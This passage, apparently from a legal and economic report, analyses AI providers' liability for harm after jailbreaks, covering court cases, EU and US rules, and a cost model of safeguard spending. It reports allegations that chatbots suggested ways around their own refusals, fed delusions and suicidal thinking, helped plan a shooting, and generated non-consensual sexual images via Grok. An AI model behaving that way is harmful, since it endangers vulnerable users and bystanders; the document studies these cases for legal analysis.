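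The type of harm limits these claims too. Product law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, so the woman in the jailbroken fraud story would still do better to sue for libel. Sexual images are a less clear case, because the main injury is usually distress, and American courts vary in how readily they compensate distress without physical injury.

### The defences a jailbreak invites

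A manufacturer is not responsible for misuse that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Providers have trouble with this defence because they train their models to refuse the requests that jailbreakers make, and their terms forbid jailbreaking. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. A company usually needs only to have been able to foresee the general kind of misuse, so a provider gains little by proving that the particular prompt was new.

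The provider has a better argument in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastics factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production, and a worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. New York's highest court ruled for the machine's manufacturer, holding that a company need not design a machine whose safety features nobody can get around, even if it could foresee that a customer would try. The worker had not cut the hole himself, so this defence can defeat an innocent person's claim.

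*Robinson* fits the jailbreaking of a hosted chatbot less well than it seems to, because the factory had altered the machine, while a jailbreaker uses the text box the company provides and doesn't change the model. The case fits better when somebody downloads a model's weights and trains the refusals out of it. Even then, the company may have had to warn people. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same New York court held that the maker of a meat grinder could be liable for not warning users about the danger of running it without its guard, even though someone else had removed the guard.

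The provider may next argue that the user's crime is a superseding cause, an event so independent that it ends the responsibility of anyone who was careless earlier. But under the Restatement of Torts, a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A filter on requests for weapon instructions exists because someone might use the instructions to hurt people, so a company that carelessly left the filter weak can't easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The provider has a stronger case if the model gave only general information that millions of people use innocently.

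When the injured person is the user who broke the safeguards, the provider can argue that the user was at fault. California reduces a plaintiff's damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. Since 2023, Florida has barred plaintiffs who were more than half at fault from recovering anything in most negligence cases. The same rules generally apply when relatives sue over a user's death.

The user's fault can reduce what an injured third party receives, even if the third party did nothing wrong. In some states, a jury may divide the blame between a careless company and a criminal, and the company then pays only its share of some or all of the damages. If the jury assigns 80% of the blame to a jailbreaker with no money, the victim may never collect most of the award.

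The user's breach of the terms of use is the provider's weakest argument. An injured third party never agreed to those terms, and American courts generally refuse to let sellers use a contract to escape liability for physical injuries from a defective consumer product. The breach is still evidence of misuse, but the rule the user broke is also evidence that the provider foresaw that misuse.

### Users who came to harm

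*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main ruling on whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty of care. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. According to Brittain's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, she alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

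In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's case continue. She held that the companies plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of such humanlike systems were foreseeable. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the output, but Conway wrote that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, and she was not prepared to decide at that stage that they are. Volokh would disagree, because he thinks a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection as a newspaper's.

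Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges need not follow it. The reasoning is also of little help with jailbreaks, because Garcia alleged that the service had harmed her son while working as designed.

OpenAI has raised a misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI already had an alternative design, because it used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. In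 October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules for such conversations before releasing the model their son used.

In November OpenAI answered that Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*). It cited its ban on getting around safeguards and its terms prohibiting the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* found the reliance on the suicide and self-harm terms hard to believe. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI counted more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot told Raine to seek help,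 and noted that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it.

The argument about causation is the stronger of the two. American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, although they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The repeated advice to seek help shows that a safeguard was working, but it also suggests that the system had detected the danger a hundred times while the conversations went on.

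Raine did get past some refusals, but *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had itself suggested how. If a jury accepts that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Blaming the boy is also awkward when a safeguard exists to protect people in distress, since they are the most likely to try to get around it. An adult who defeats the same safeguard out of curiosity and injures himself would have a much weaker claim.

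In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge can handle pretrial matters. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, including one by a Lebanese father over his 15-year-old son's suicide, as reported in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight states have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the attorneys general filed separately on 14 October but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints share long identical passages.

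### Strangers who came to harm

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and seriously wounded five at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and defective design, according to Waagmeester's (2026) report on its announcement, *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*.

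In her *Complaint*, Joshi (2026) alleges that Ikner had talked with ChatGPT for months, and that it identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them. She argues that the conversations as a whole would have convinced any thinking human that he was planning an attack, and that ChatGPT was either defective or never designed to recognise such a threat. The design she proposes would stop conversations that cumulatively encourage violence and would send high-risk ones to a human reviewer.

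State authorities have said that ChatGPT also told the gunman when and where he would find the most people (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said such information was publicly available. In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi responded in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No outlet had reported a ruling by early December. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

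OpenAI's point about public information is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT taught the gunman something, but a poor one to the claim about detection. OpenAI had all the conversations on its own computers, whereas a library book on firearms carries no record of what else its reader has asked. *Tarasoff* gives Joshi only partial support on whether OpenAI had a duty to look at those conversations, because the therapist in that case had actually concluded that his patient was dangerous.

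On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot dead two family members and then six people at a school. OpenAI has admitted that it had already found the shooter's use of ChatGPT concerning enough to ban the account, and the shooter got round the ban by opening a second one, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

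A ban is a safeguard, so the second account is the closest thing to a jailbreak in these shooting cases. But it doesn't help OpenAI much, because the victims' families complain mainly that the company did not tell the police. Telling the police would have been useful whether or not the ban worked. The easier a ban is to evade, the stronger the argument that a company must do more once it has spotted a dangerous person. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to have the American suits dismissed, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them.

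In another case, a man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit brought by relatives. The claims on behalf of the son and the mother rest on the same conversations, but OpenAI can raise the son's own fault and his breach of the terms only against the claim on his behalf.

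Someone other than the user can sometimes get a court's help before harm happens. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide liability. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so complying took almost no effort, but preventing him from opening a second account would have been harder.

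### The Grok images

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image generator to everyone on X. Until then, only paying subscribers could tag Grok under a post and have it edit the picture. In the following weeks, users had Grok publicly edit pictures of thousands of people to undress them. xAI restricted the feature to paying users again on 8 January 2026.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced vary. *The New York Times* found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had once sued, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Plaintiffs'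 lawyers give a lower figure of hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

CCDH's sample was large enough to give a reliable total, but the figure for children rests on only about a hundred of its pictures. CCDH also defined sexualised images broadly, including pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. It did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist, or count how many of the real people had consented. The totals show how readily Grok made sexual images, but not how many were unlawful or how many users had to defeat a safeguard first.

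A South Carolina woman, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version of her in a revealing bikini. She says the picture stayed up for three days, more than a hundred people viewed it, and X refused to remove it. Her lawyers filed the class action on 23 January with eleven claims, including product liability, negligence and defamation (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

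According to KQED, the plaintiffs say that users gave Grok instructions like "Remove her clothes". Such a request is not a jailbreak. Doe's lawyers also quote xAI's own published instructions for Grok, under which it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" outside certain listed policies. If that is how the company configured the model, the user who asked had no safeguard to break, and xAI could argue only that its terms prohibited what its software readily did. Some users probably did use adversarial prompts, as Musk claimed, but xAI would have to show that one was used to produce the particular image in the case.

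That could matter to the class action, because a court will let one case cover thousands of people only if their claims raise the same important questions. If the judge thinks the outcome depends on the prompt behind each picture, xAI has a good argument for making every victim sue separately. The plaintiffs will want to focus on the instructions and filters that applied to everyone.

One of the four plaintiffs is not alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to make sexualised images of her from photographs taken when she was a minor. Nobody posted those images on X, so her claim depends on Grok's design and not on the platform. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee brought a separate suit in California, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material.

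Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI, filed in New York in January, alleges defective design among other things. xAI tried to have both her case and the Doe case heard in Texas, and it also asked for the Doe case to be paused during related criminal proceedings. In late September the judge in San José refused to transfer or pause the Doe case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

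These early rulings concern where and when xAI must answer, and none reported by early December decides whether Section 230 protects it. When the teenagers filed the Tennessee case, Miller (2026) observed in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that it could test this question. xAI hinted at its likely argument when it called Grok a "neutral tool" in its suit against Harwood, echoing *Roommates.com*. The plaintiffs will answer that Grok supplied the nudity, and they can add that they are suing over a product's design, as the parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* did.

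The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in London under data protection law and for misuse of private information. After she condemned the images of other women in January, users had Grok make sexual pictures and videos of her. She says one video showed details no user had requested, such as men pulling up her clothing, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*. If she can prove this, xAI cannot blame the user for the whole video, whatever the prompt said. Her claim also relies on the duty under UK data protection rules to design systems to protect privacy. She wants damages and an order requiring xAI to delete the images and take permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making more. xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported on the case.

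A court can hardly promise her the second part, because the filter would have to recognise her face in any photograph, under any description, and some users would try to get around it. But such an order puts xAI in a worse position after a jailbreak, because the question becomes whether its measures were effective rather than whether it should have foreseen the picture.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images. They accuse SpaceXSI of designing Grok without obviously necessary safeguards and of falsely telling consumers that it protected them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Section 230 is unlikely to block the second claim, because it concerns the company's own statements. A company that makes the usual argument that determined users beat its strong safeguards must also expect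 the states to ask how much effort that took, and to treat an easy bypass as proof that its safety claims were false.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, answers some questions that American judges are still debating. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied in the course of business.

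A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's preamble extends to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by careless machine operators or children. A teenager who talks a chatbot out of a refusal fits that description fairly well, but a man who spends a night extracting weapon instructions does not. In his case, the provider will argue that the public cannot expect a product to withstand such use.

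Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product's security. By analogy, a provider with defective safeguards could not reduce a victim's compensation by blaming the jailbreaker, although an American company sometimes can. The victim must still prove the defect, and a successful jailbreak isn't proof of one. If the jailbreaker is the one injured, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

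Other provisions also suit jailbreak cases. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. The judge can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. It can normally escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update that was within its control. This exception is important for hosted chatbots. A provider that learns of a jailbreak in January and still hasn't fixed the weakness when someone is hurt in June can't defend itself by showing that the model wasn't defective at release.

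The directive doesn't cover the fraud story because, as Feng noted, it leaves out harm to reputation. But it covers medically recognised harm to mental health, so a woman who develops diagnosed depression after someone circulates a sexual image of her could bring a claim.

A provider may still be able to argue that the harm came from information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, reasoning much as the American judges had in the mushroom case. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from product liability. There seems to be good reason to treat chatbots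 differently, because they generate advice for the person asking and their designers can influence how they do it, but national courts will have to decide.

### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore can't base its defence solely on the claim that nobody at the company chose what the model did.

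AB 316 has much less effect on jailbreak cases, because it expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. It does not bar OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, which depends on the boy's conduct rather than the chatbot's independence. The law may even encourage providers to blame users, since they can no longer argue that the chatbot acted independently.

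The proposed AI LEAD Act would go further, classifying AI systems as products nationwide and letting injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys someone else's model could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the Republican who had also tried to exclude AI from Section 230, introduced the bill in September 2025.

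Congress has not passed the bill. It would settle whether software counts as a product, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in the design, and a developer with good safeguards could cite the need for a jailbreak as evidence of reasonable care. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a person's rights under it or unreasonably limit a company's liability. Users who accepted a provider's terms would then be in nearly the same position as people who never saw them, except that a jury could still hold a jailbreak against the user who wrote it.

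## How does each rule change what a provider spends on safeguards?

A provider that never has to compensate strangers has little financial reason to protect them from its users. In theory, making it pay for the harm they suffer, under either strict liability or negligence, leads it to spend about as much on safeguards as that harm justifies. In practice, many victims never claim because they can't identify the model or afford a lawyer, which reduces what a provider gains from better safeguards.

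### The economic model of accidents

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out economists' standard model for this problem. Someone whose activity can hurt others spends an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and each accident causes harm h. The best level of spending minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of precautions would reduce expected harm by one dollar.

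A provider spends x a year on safeguards, and a share p(x) of jailbreak attempts succeeds. If users make N attempts a year, the total to minimise is x + N × p(x) × h.

The model also assumes diminishing returns, so that the first million dollars prevents more harm than the tenth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a formula with this property. It sets the avoidable cost of accidents at b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data, b is the size of the problem and β measures how easily the AI model learns. Halving this cost takes twice as much data if β is 1, and four times as much if β is ½. Tsoy intends the formula for everyday failures, not catastrophes.

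Suppose users try to jailbreak a provider's model 10,000 times a year, and each success causes $10,000 of harm. The provider has four options.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Attempts that succeed | Yearly harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $50m | $50m |
| Basic | $5m | 10% | $10m | $15m |
| Strong | $9m | 4% | $4m | $13m |
| Maximum | $15m | 2% | $2m | $17m |

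Strong safeguards are best because upgrading from basic to strong costs $4m and prevents $6m of harm, while going from strong to maximum costs another $6m and prevents only $2m more. Strong safeguards still leave 400 successful jailbreaks a year. Judge Learned Hand used the same comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his test, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

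### What the provider would choose

The provider compares its own costs, not society's. It pays for its safeguards under every rule, and the law determines how much of the harm it also pays for. The next table shows the provider's yearly cost in millions of dollars.

| Rule | None | Basic | Strong | Maximum | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 0 | 5 | 9 | 15 | None |
| Strict liability | 50 | 15 | 13 | 17 | Strong |
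| Negligence, with strong safeguards as the standard | 50 | 15 | 9 | 15 | Strong |
| Strict liability, if 30% of harm leads to a successful claim | 15 | 8 | 10.2 | 15.6 | Basic |
| Negligence, if 30% of harm leads to a successful claim | 15 | 8 | 9 | 15 | Basic |
| Liability only after notice, if 20% of harm follows notice | 10 | 7 | 9.8 | 15.4 | Basic |
| Penalty of $500,000 per success | 2,500 | 505 | 209 | 115 | Withdraws a feature that earns $60m |

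Under strict liability, the provider's costs match society's, so it chooses strong safeguards and pays $4m in damages. It makes the same choice under negligence, because spending $9m meets the standard. Spending more would gain it nothing, and spending less would make it liable for the harm. Under negligence, the victims of the remaining 400 jailbreaks bear the $4m themselves. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) likewise found that either rule can lead an online platform to take efficient precautions.

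Under strict liability a court needs to know only the harm, but under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the company did. A court can't observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or, for a provider, perhaps how attentively staff read the alerts from flagged accounts. A negligence standard tends to leave out such care, so a company can spend less on it, whereas a strictly liable company has to pay for the harm that results.

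Negligence also gives a provider too little reason to consider whether it should offer a risky feature at all. Suppose the feature earns only $11m a year, and its users could easily do without it. With strong safeguards, it costs society $13m. A strictly liable provider would shut it down, but under negligence the provider would spend $9m on safeguards, keep the feature and make $2m.

Strict liability brings more lawsuits, and lawsuits are expensive. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, cite studies finding that injured people typically receive less than half of what defendants pay. At that rate, defendants would have to pay more than $8m for the victims to receive $4m. Negligence cases are fewer but more complicated, since the parties argue over what was reasonable. Spier and Van Loo would normally base liability on fault, but they think strict liability could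 make sense for something like child pornography if a platform could not avoid the harm even with reasonable care.

Setting the negligence standard too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. If courts accept basic safeguards as reasonable, the provider will stop there and leave victims with $10m of harm. If courts require maximum safeguards, the provider will still choose strong ones, because paying $4m in damages is cheaper than spending another $6m on safeguards.

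Missing claims do more to weaken the provider's incentive to spend on safeguards. Under strict liability, the provider in the example will choose strong safeguards only if more than two thirds of the harm leads to successful claims. Under negligence, the threshold can be as low as 40%, because a provider that meets the standard isn't liable for the remaining harm. But if courts award damages only for jailbreaks that strong safeguards would have stopped, the threshold rises to two thirds again. The share of jailbreak harm that leads to successful claims may well be below both thresholds. For example, a woman who finds a sexual image of herself online may have no idea which model made it.

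Courts can compensate for missing claims by raising damages, and Spier and Van Loo favour punitive awards where victims can't easily sue. If 30% of the harm leads to successful claims, the right award under strict liability is about $33,000 for each $10,000 of harm. A penalty of $500,000 would be right if only one in fifty successful extractions led to a penalty. If every one does, the provider loses money even with maximum safeguards and withdraws the feature. Society then loses a feature that earned $60m and would have cost $13m with strong safeguards.

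Evidence from other industries suggests a similar pattern. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in a study discussed by Spier and Van Loo, found that American manufacturers facing somewhat more liability spent more on research and development, but those facing very high liability spent less. Researchers studying medical devices have also associated caps on damages with fewer new patents. None of this research concerned AI, and a correlation across industries can't show where liability for a chatbot would become excessive.

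### Reputation and users who cannot pay

Even an immune provider may buy some safeguards, because scandals drive customers away. In the example, basic safeguards would pay for themselves if each successful jailbreak cost the provider more than $1,250 in lost business. For strong safeguards, the loss would have to be about $6,700 per successful jailbreak.

How close a company comes to those figures depends on who gets hurt. Customers may pay more for a chatbot that won't harm their children. But Spier and Van Loo argue that the market gives platforms too little reason to protect "involuntary bystanders", who suffer whether or not they use the service. Most victims of jailbreaks are in that position. They can't put pressure on the provider by cancelling a subscription, and the user who hurts them may be satisfied with the service.

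Business customers could put more pressure on a provider. In Tsoy's model, companies that build a provider's model into their own products bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it owes the victims nothing. However, it bargains over the price with each customer and captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't necessarily fix this, since Tsoy finds a similar outcome in that case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the broader lesson from accident law that a company with no exposure to a loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

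In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) conclude that platform liability is unnecessary when the companies that cause harm through a platform are fully liable and can afford to pay. When those companies can't afford to pay, making the platform cover the shortfall gives it a reason to detect and block them. Many jailbreakers can't pay either, so a similar argument supports making the provider cover the rest instead of holding only the jailbreaker liable.

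Rules for dividing blame can defeat this purpose. If the provider owes only its own share and a jury sets that share at 20%, the provider in the example would choose basic safeguards, just as it would if only 20% of the harm followed notice. Joint and several liability avoids the problem by letting a victim collect the whole award from any party at fault. But in some versions of the rule, a party owes the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested whether mock jurors adjust the shares they assign to trigger the rule.

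The provider may also recover its costs by raising prices. Spier and Van Loo describe research on gun manufacturers whose customers include hunters and criminals. If manufacturers must pay for all the harm and criminals are willing to pay more than hunters, rising prices drive out the hunters first. Higher chatbot prices could similarly drive out honest users if jailbreakers valued the product more. Closing abusive accounts would target the problem better than charging everyone more.

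### Lawful requests, small companies and open models

The example assumes that safeguards inconvenience nobody. Suppose strong safeguards refuse lawful requests worth $3m a year to users, while basic ones refuse hardly any. The cost to society of strong safeguards then rises to $16m, so basic ones, at $15m, are the better choice. A strictly liable provider would still choose strong safeguards unless it lost enough business from the refusals.

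Spier and Van Loo set damages equal to net harm, which is the harm to victims minus the benefit to other people. In their example, some content on a platform causes harm of 40, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30. It should stay up, because the total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. The platform will remove the content if it has to pay for the full harm of 40, but will keep it if it has to pay only the net harm of 25. The calculation is sound, but it would be hard to apply to a jailbroken output. A sexual image of a woman made without her consent has no benefit that a court should deduct from her damages. The benefits come from the lawful answers that a stricter filter would block, and they should be weighed when deciding what safeguards are reasonable.

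Henderson and colleagues worry that liability for false statements would lead companies to build models that say only nice things about people or refuse to discuss them. Such a model might conceal true information about a sexual predator.

Safeguards are relatively more expensive for small companies. If a start-up's model attracts 1,000 attempts a year and basic safeguards still cost $5m, they would prevent only $4m of harm. A court that expected the start-up to match a large provider's $9m in spending would probably drive it out of business. The start-up could avoid some of the expense by buying a ready-made filter or using a model that somebody else has made safe.

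Spier and Van Loo doubt that liability favours big companies. They cite a study of hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, which found that greater liability led to about 20% more small corporations in the American economy. But the increase may reflect hazardous work moving to small companies that victims couldn't usefully sue, because companies with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying.

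Liability costs developers of open-weight models even more, because they lose most of their control over a model when they release it. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any liability would in effect be strict for these developers, since a company that keeps its model on its own computers can always do more to prevent misuse. That goes too far, because a court could ask what a reasonable open-weight developer would have done before release. That standard would be lower, though, and victims would bear more of the harm.

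Open models also reduce what other companies' safeguards achieve. If half the jailbreakers whom strong safeguards would have stopped got the same output from an open model, upgrading from basic to strong would prevent only $3m of harm and no longer justify its $4m cost. This is a reason to apply the same rules to open-weight developers, though the rules would have little effect on copies already in circulation or on developers abroad.

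### Insurance

An insured provider has less reason to spend on safeguards unless its premium depends on them. If insurance covered all of its liability at a flat premium, the provider in the example would spend as if it were immune from liability. An insurer that tested models and charged less for strong safeguards could restore the incentive, and it might judge safeguards better than a jury would. The insurer would need good data on jailbreak losses, but few cases have led to an award.

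According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), several existing kinds of insurance might cover an AI developer, including general liability insurance and policies for technology companies' professional errors. But insurers are excluding AI from more of their policies. A large provider can pay claims from its own funds, while an uninsured start-up may fail and leave the victim without compensation.

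Ball warns of a repeat of the 1980s, when uncertainty about American liability law made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for many businesses, including vaccine makers and day care centres. Later reforms, such as caps on some damages, made the system more predictable. This history is a good argument for clear rules, which can still be strict.

### Can a provider escape liability by not looking?

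When liability depends on what a provider knows, the provider can profit from not knowing. *Stratton Oakmont* created a similar problem for websites in 1995, and the Cato Institute (2026) describes one response as being "purposefully ignorant" of users' content. Henderson and colleagues see the same danger for AI. Where liability requires recklessness or worse, a company might avoid examining what its model says or why. If it keeps correcting the model by hand, those corrections show that it knew what could go wrong.

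The invented provider faces this problem if it pays only for harm that follows notice. With basic safeguards, it pays $2m of the $10m in harm. Monitoring conversations would cost $1m a year and reduce the harm to $7m, but the provider would have to pay for the 60% of that harm it now knew about. The cost to society would fall from $15m to $13m, but the provider's own cost would rise from $7m to $10.2m, so it would save money by not monitoring.

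That result depends on making the provider pay for everything it knows about, even if it responds sensibly. Volokh and Feng would both require only reasonable steps after a complaint, so knowledge would expose a careful company to much less liability. Strict liability removes the problem altogether, because the provider pays whether or not it knew and gains by finding weaknesses early.

A negligence rule has mixed effects on safeguard spending, because test results can be evidence of either care or carelessness. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat developers as knowing about risks that their own logs or risk assessments revealed. It compares them with the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), who lost barges in a storm after failing to equip their tugs with working radios. Those owners never received the weather warnings, whereas a developer whose logs reveal a risk has already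 been warned. But having no logs may not protect a company. The tugboat owners were held liable because they should have had radios, and a court could likewise find that a reasonable provider would have tested its model.

The law treats wilful blindness as knowledge, which is the usual reply to concerns about deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that cancelled its testing after an engineer warned of a particular weakness might meet that definition.

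The Court, however, intended wilful blindness to be harder to prove than recklessness or negligence, and a company that never set up a testing programme may not have taken any deliberate step to avoid knowledge. The company must also have avoided learning the relevant fact. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a copyright case that Henderson and colleagues cite, an appeals court required knowledge of specific infringements, though wilful blindness to them could be enough. A provider that avoids learning how often its safeguards fail has not necessarily avoided learning that its model libelled a particular woman. Henderson and colleagues think a more general approach to knowledge would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, but they consider the question unsettled.

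Rules of evidence may work better. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deploying company controlled the logging. If a court assumed that the missing records would have favoured the victim, a company would take a risk by destroying them or never creating them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a rule that would have a similar effect. A developer that blamed a jailbreak would have to identify the user, prove that a jailbreak occurred, and possibly prove that its safeguards were sufficient. Only sophisticated attacks would count as an excuse. A company could hardly prove any of this without records. However, requiring it to identify every user would penalise services that allow anonymous use for good reasons.

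### Safe harbours with conditions

A conditional safe harbour frees a company from some liability if it takes specified precautions. In the example, a safe harbour that required strong safeguards would work much like the negligence standard, except that the provider would know the standard in advance.

Companies will join a safe harbour only if the protection is worth more than the conditions cost. Under full strict liability, a provider would spend $9m to meet the conditions because its total cost would otherwise be $13m. If only 30% of the harm leads to successful claims, it would decline, because it can choose basic safeguards and pay $8m in all. A safe harbour that required only basic safeguards would attract it, but it would have bought those anyway, and victims would lose $3m in compensation. A provider that fears an unpredictable jury might pay somewhat more for certainty, while one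 that is already immune from liability would have no reason to join.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, serves a client using an AI product that makes an error. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

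To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card describing how it tested the product and what risks remain, publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and explain the product's known failures to professionals. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. If the developer discovered a significant new kind of failure, it would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update.

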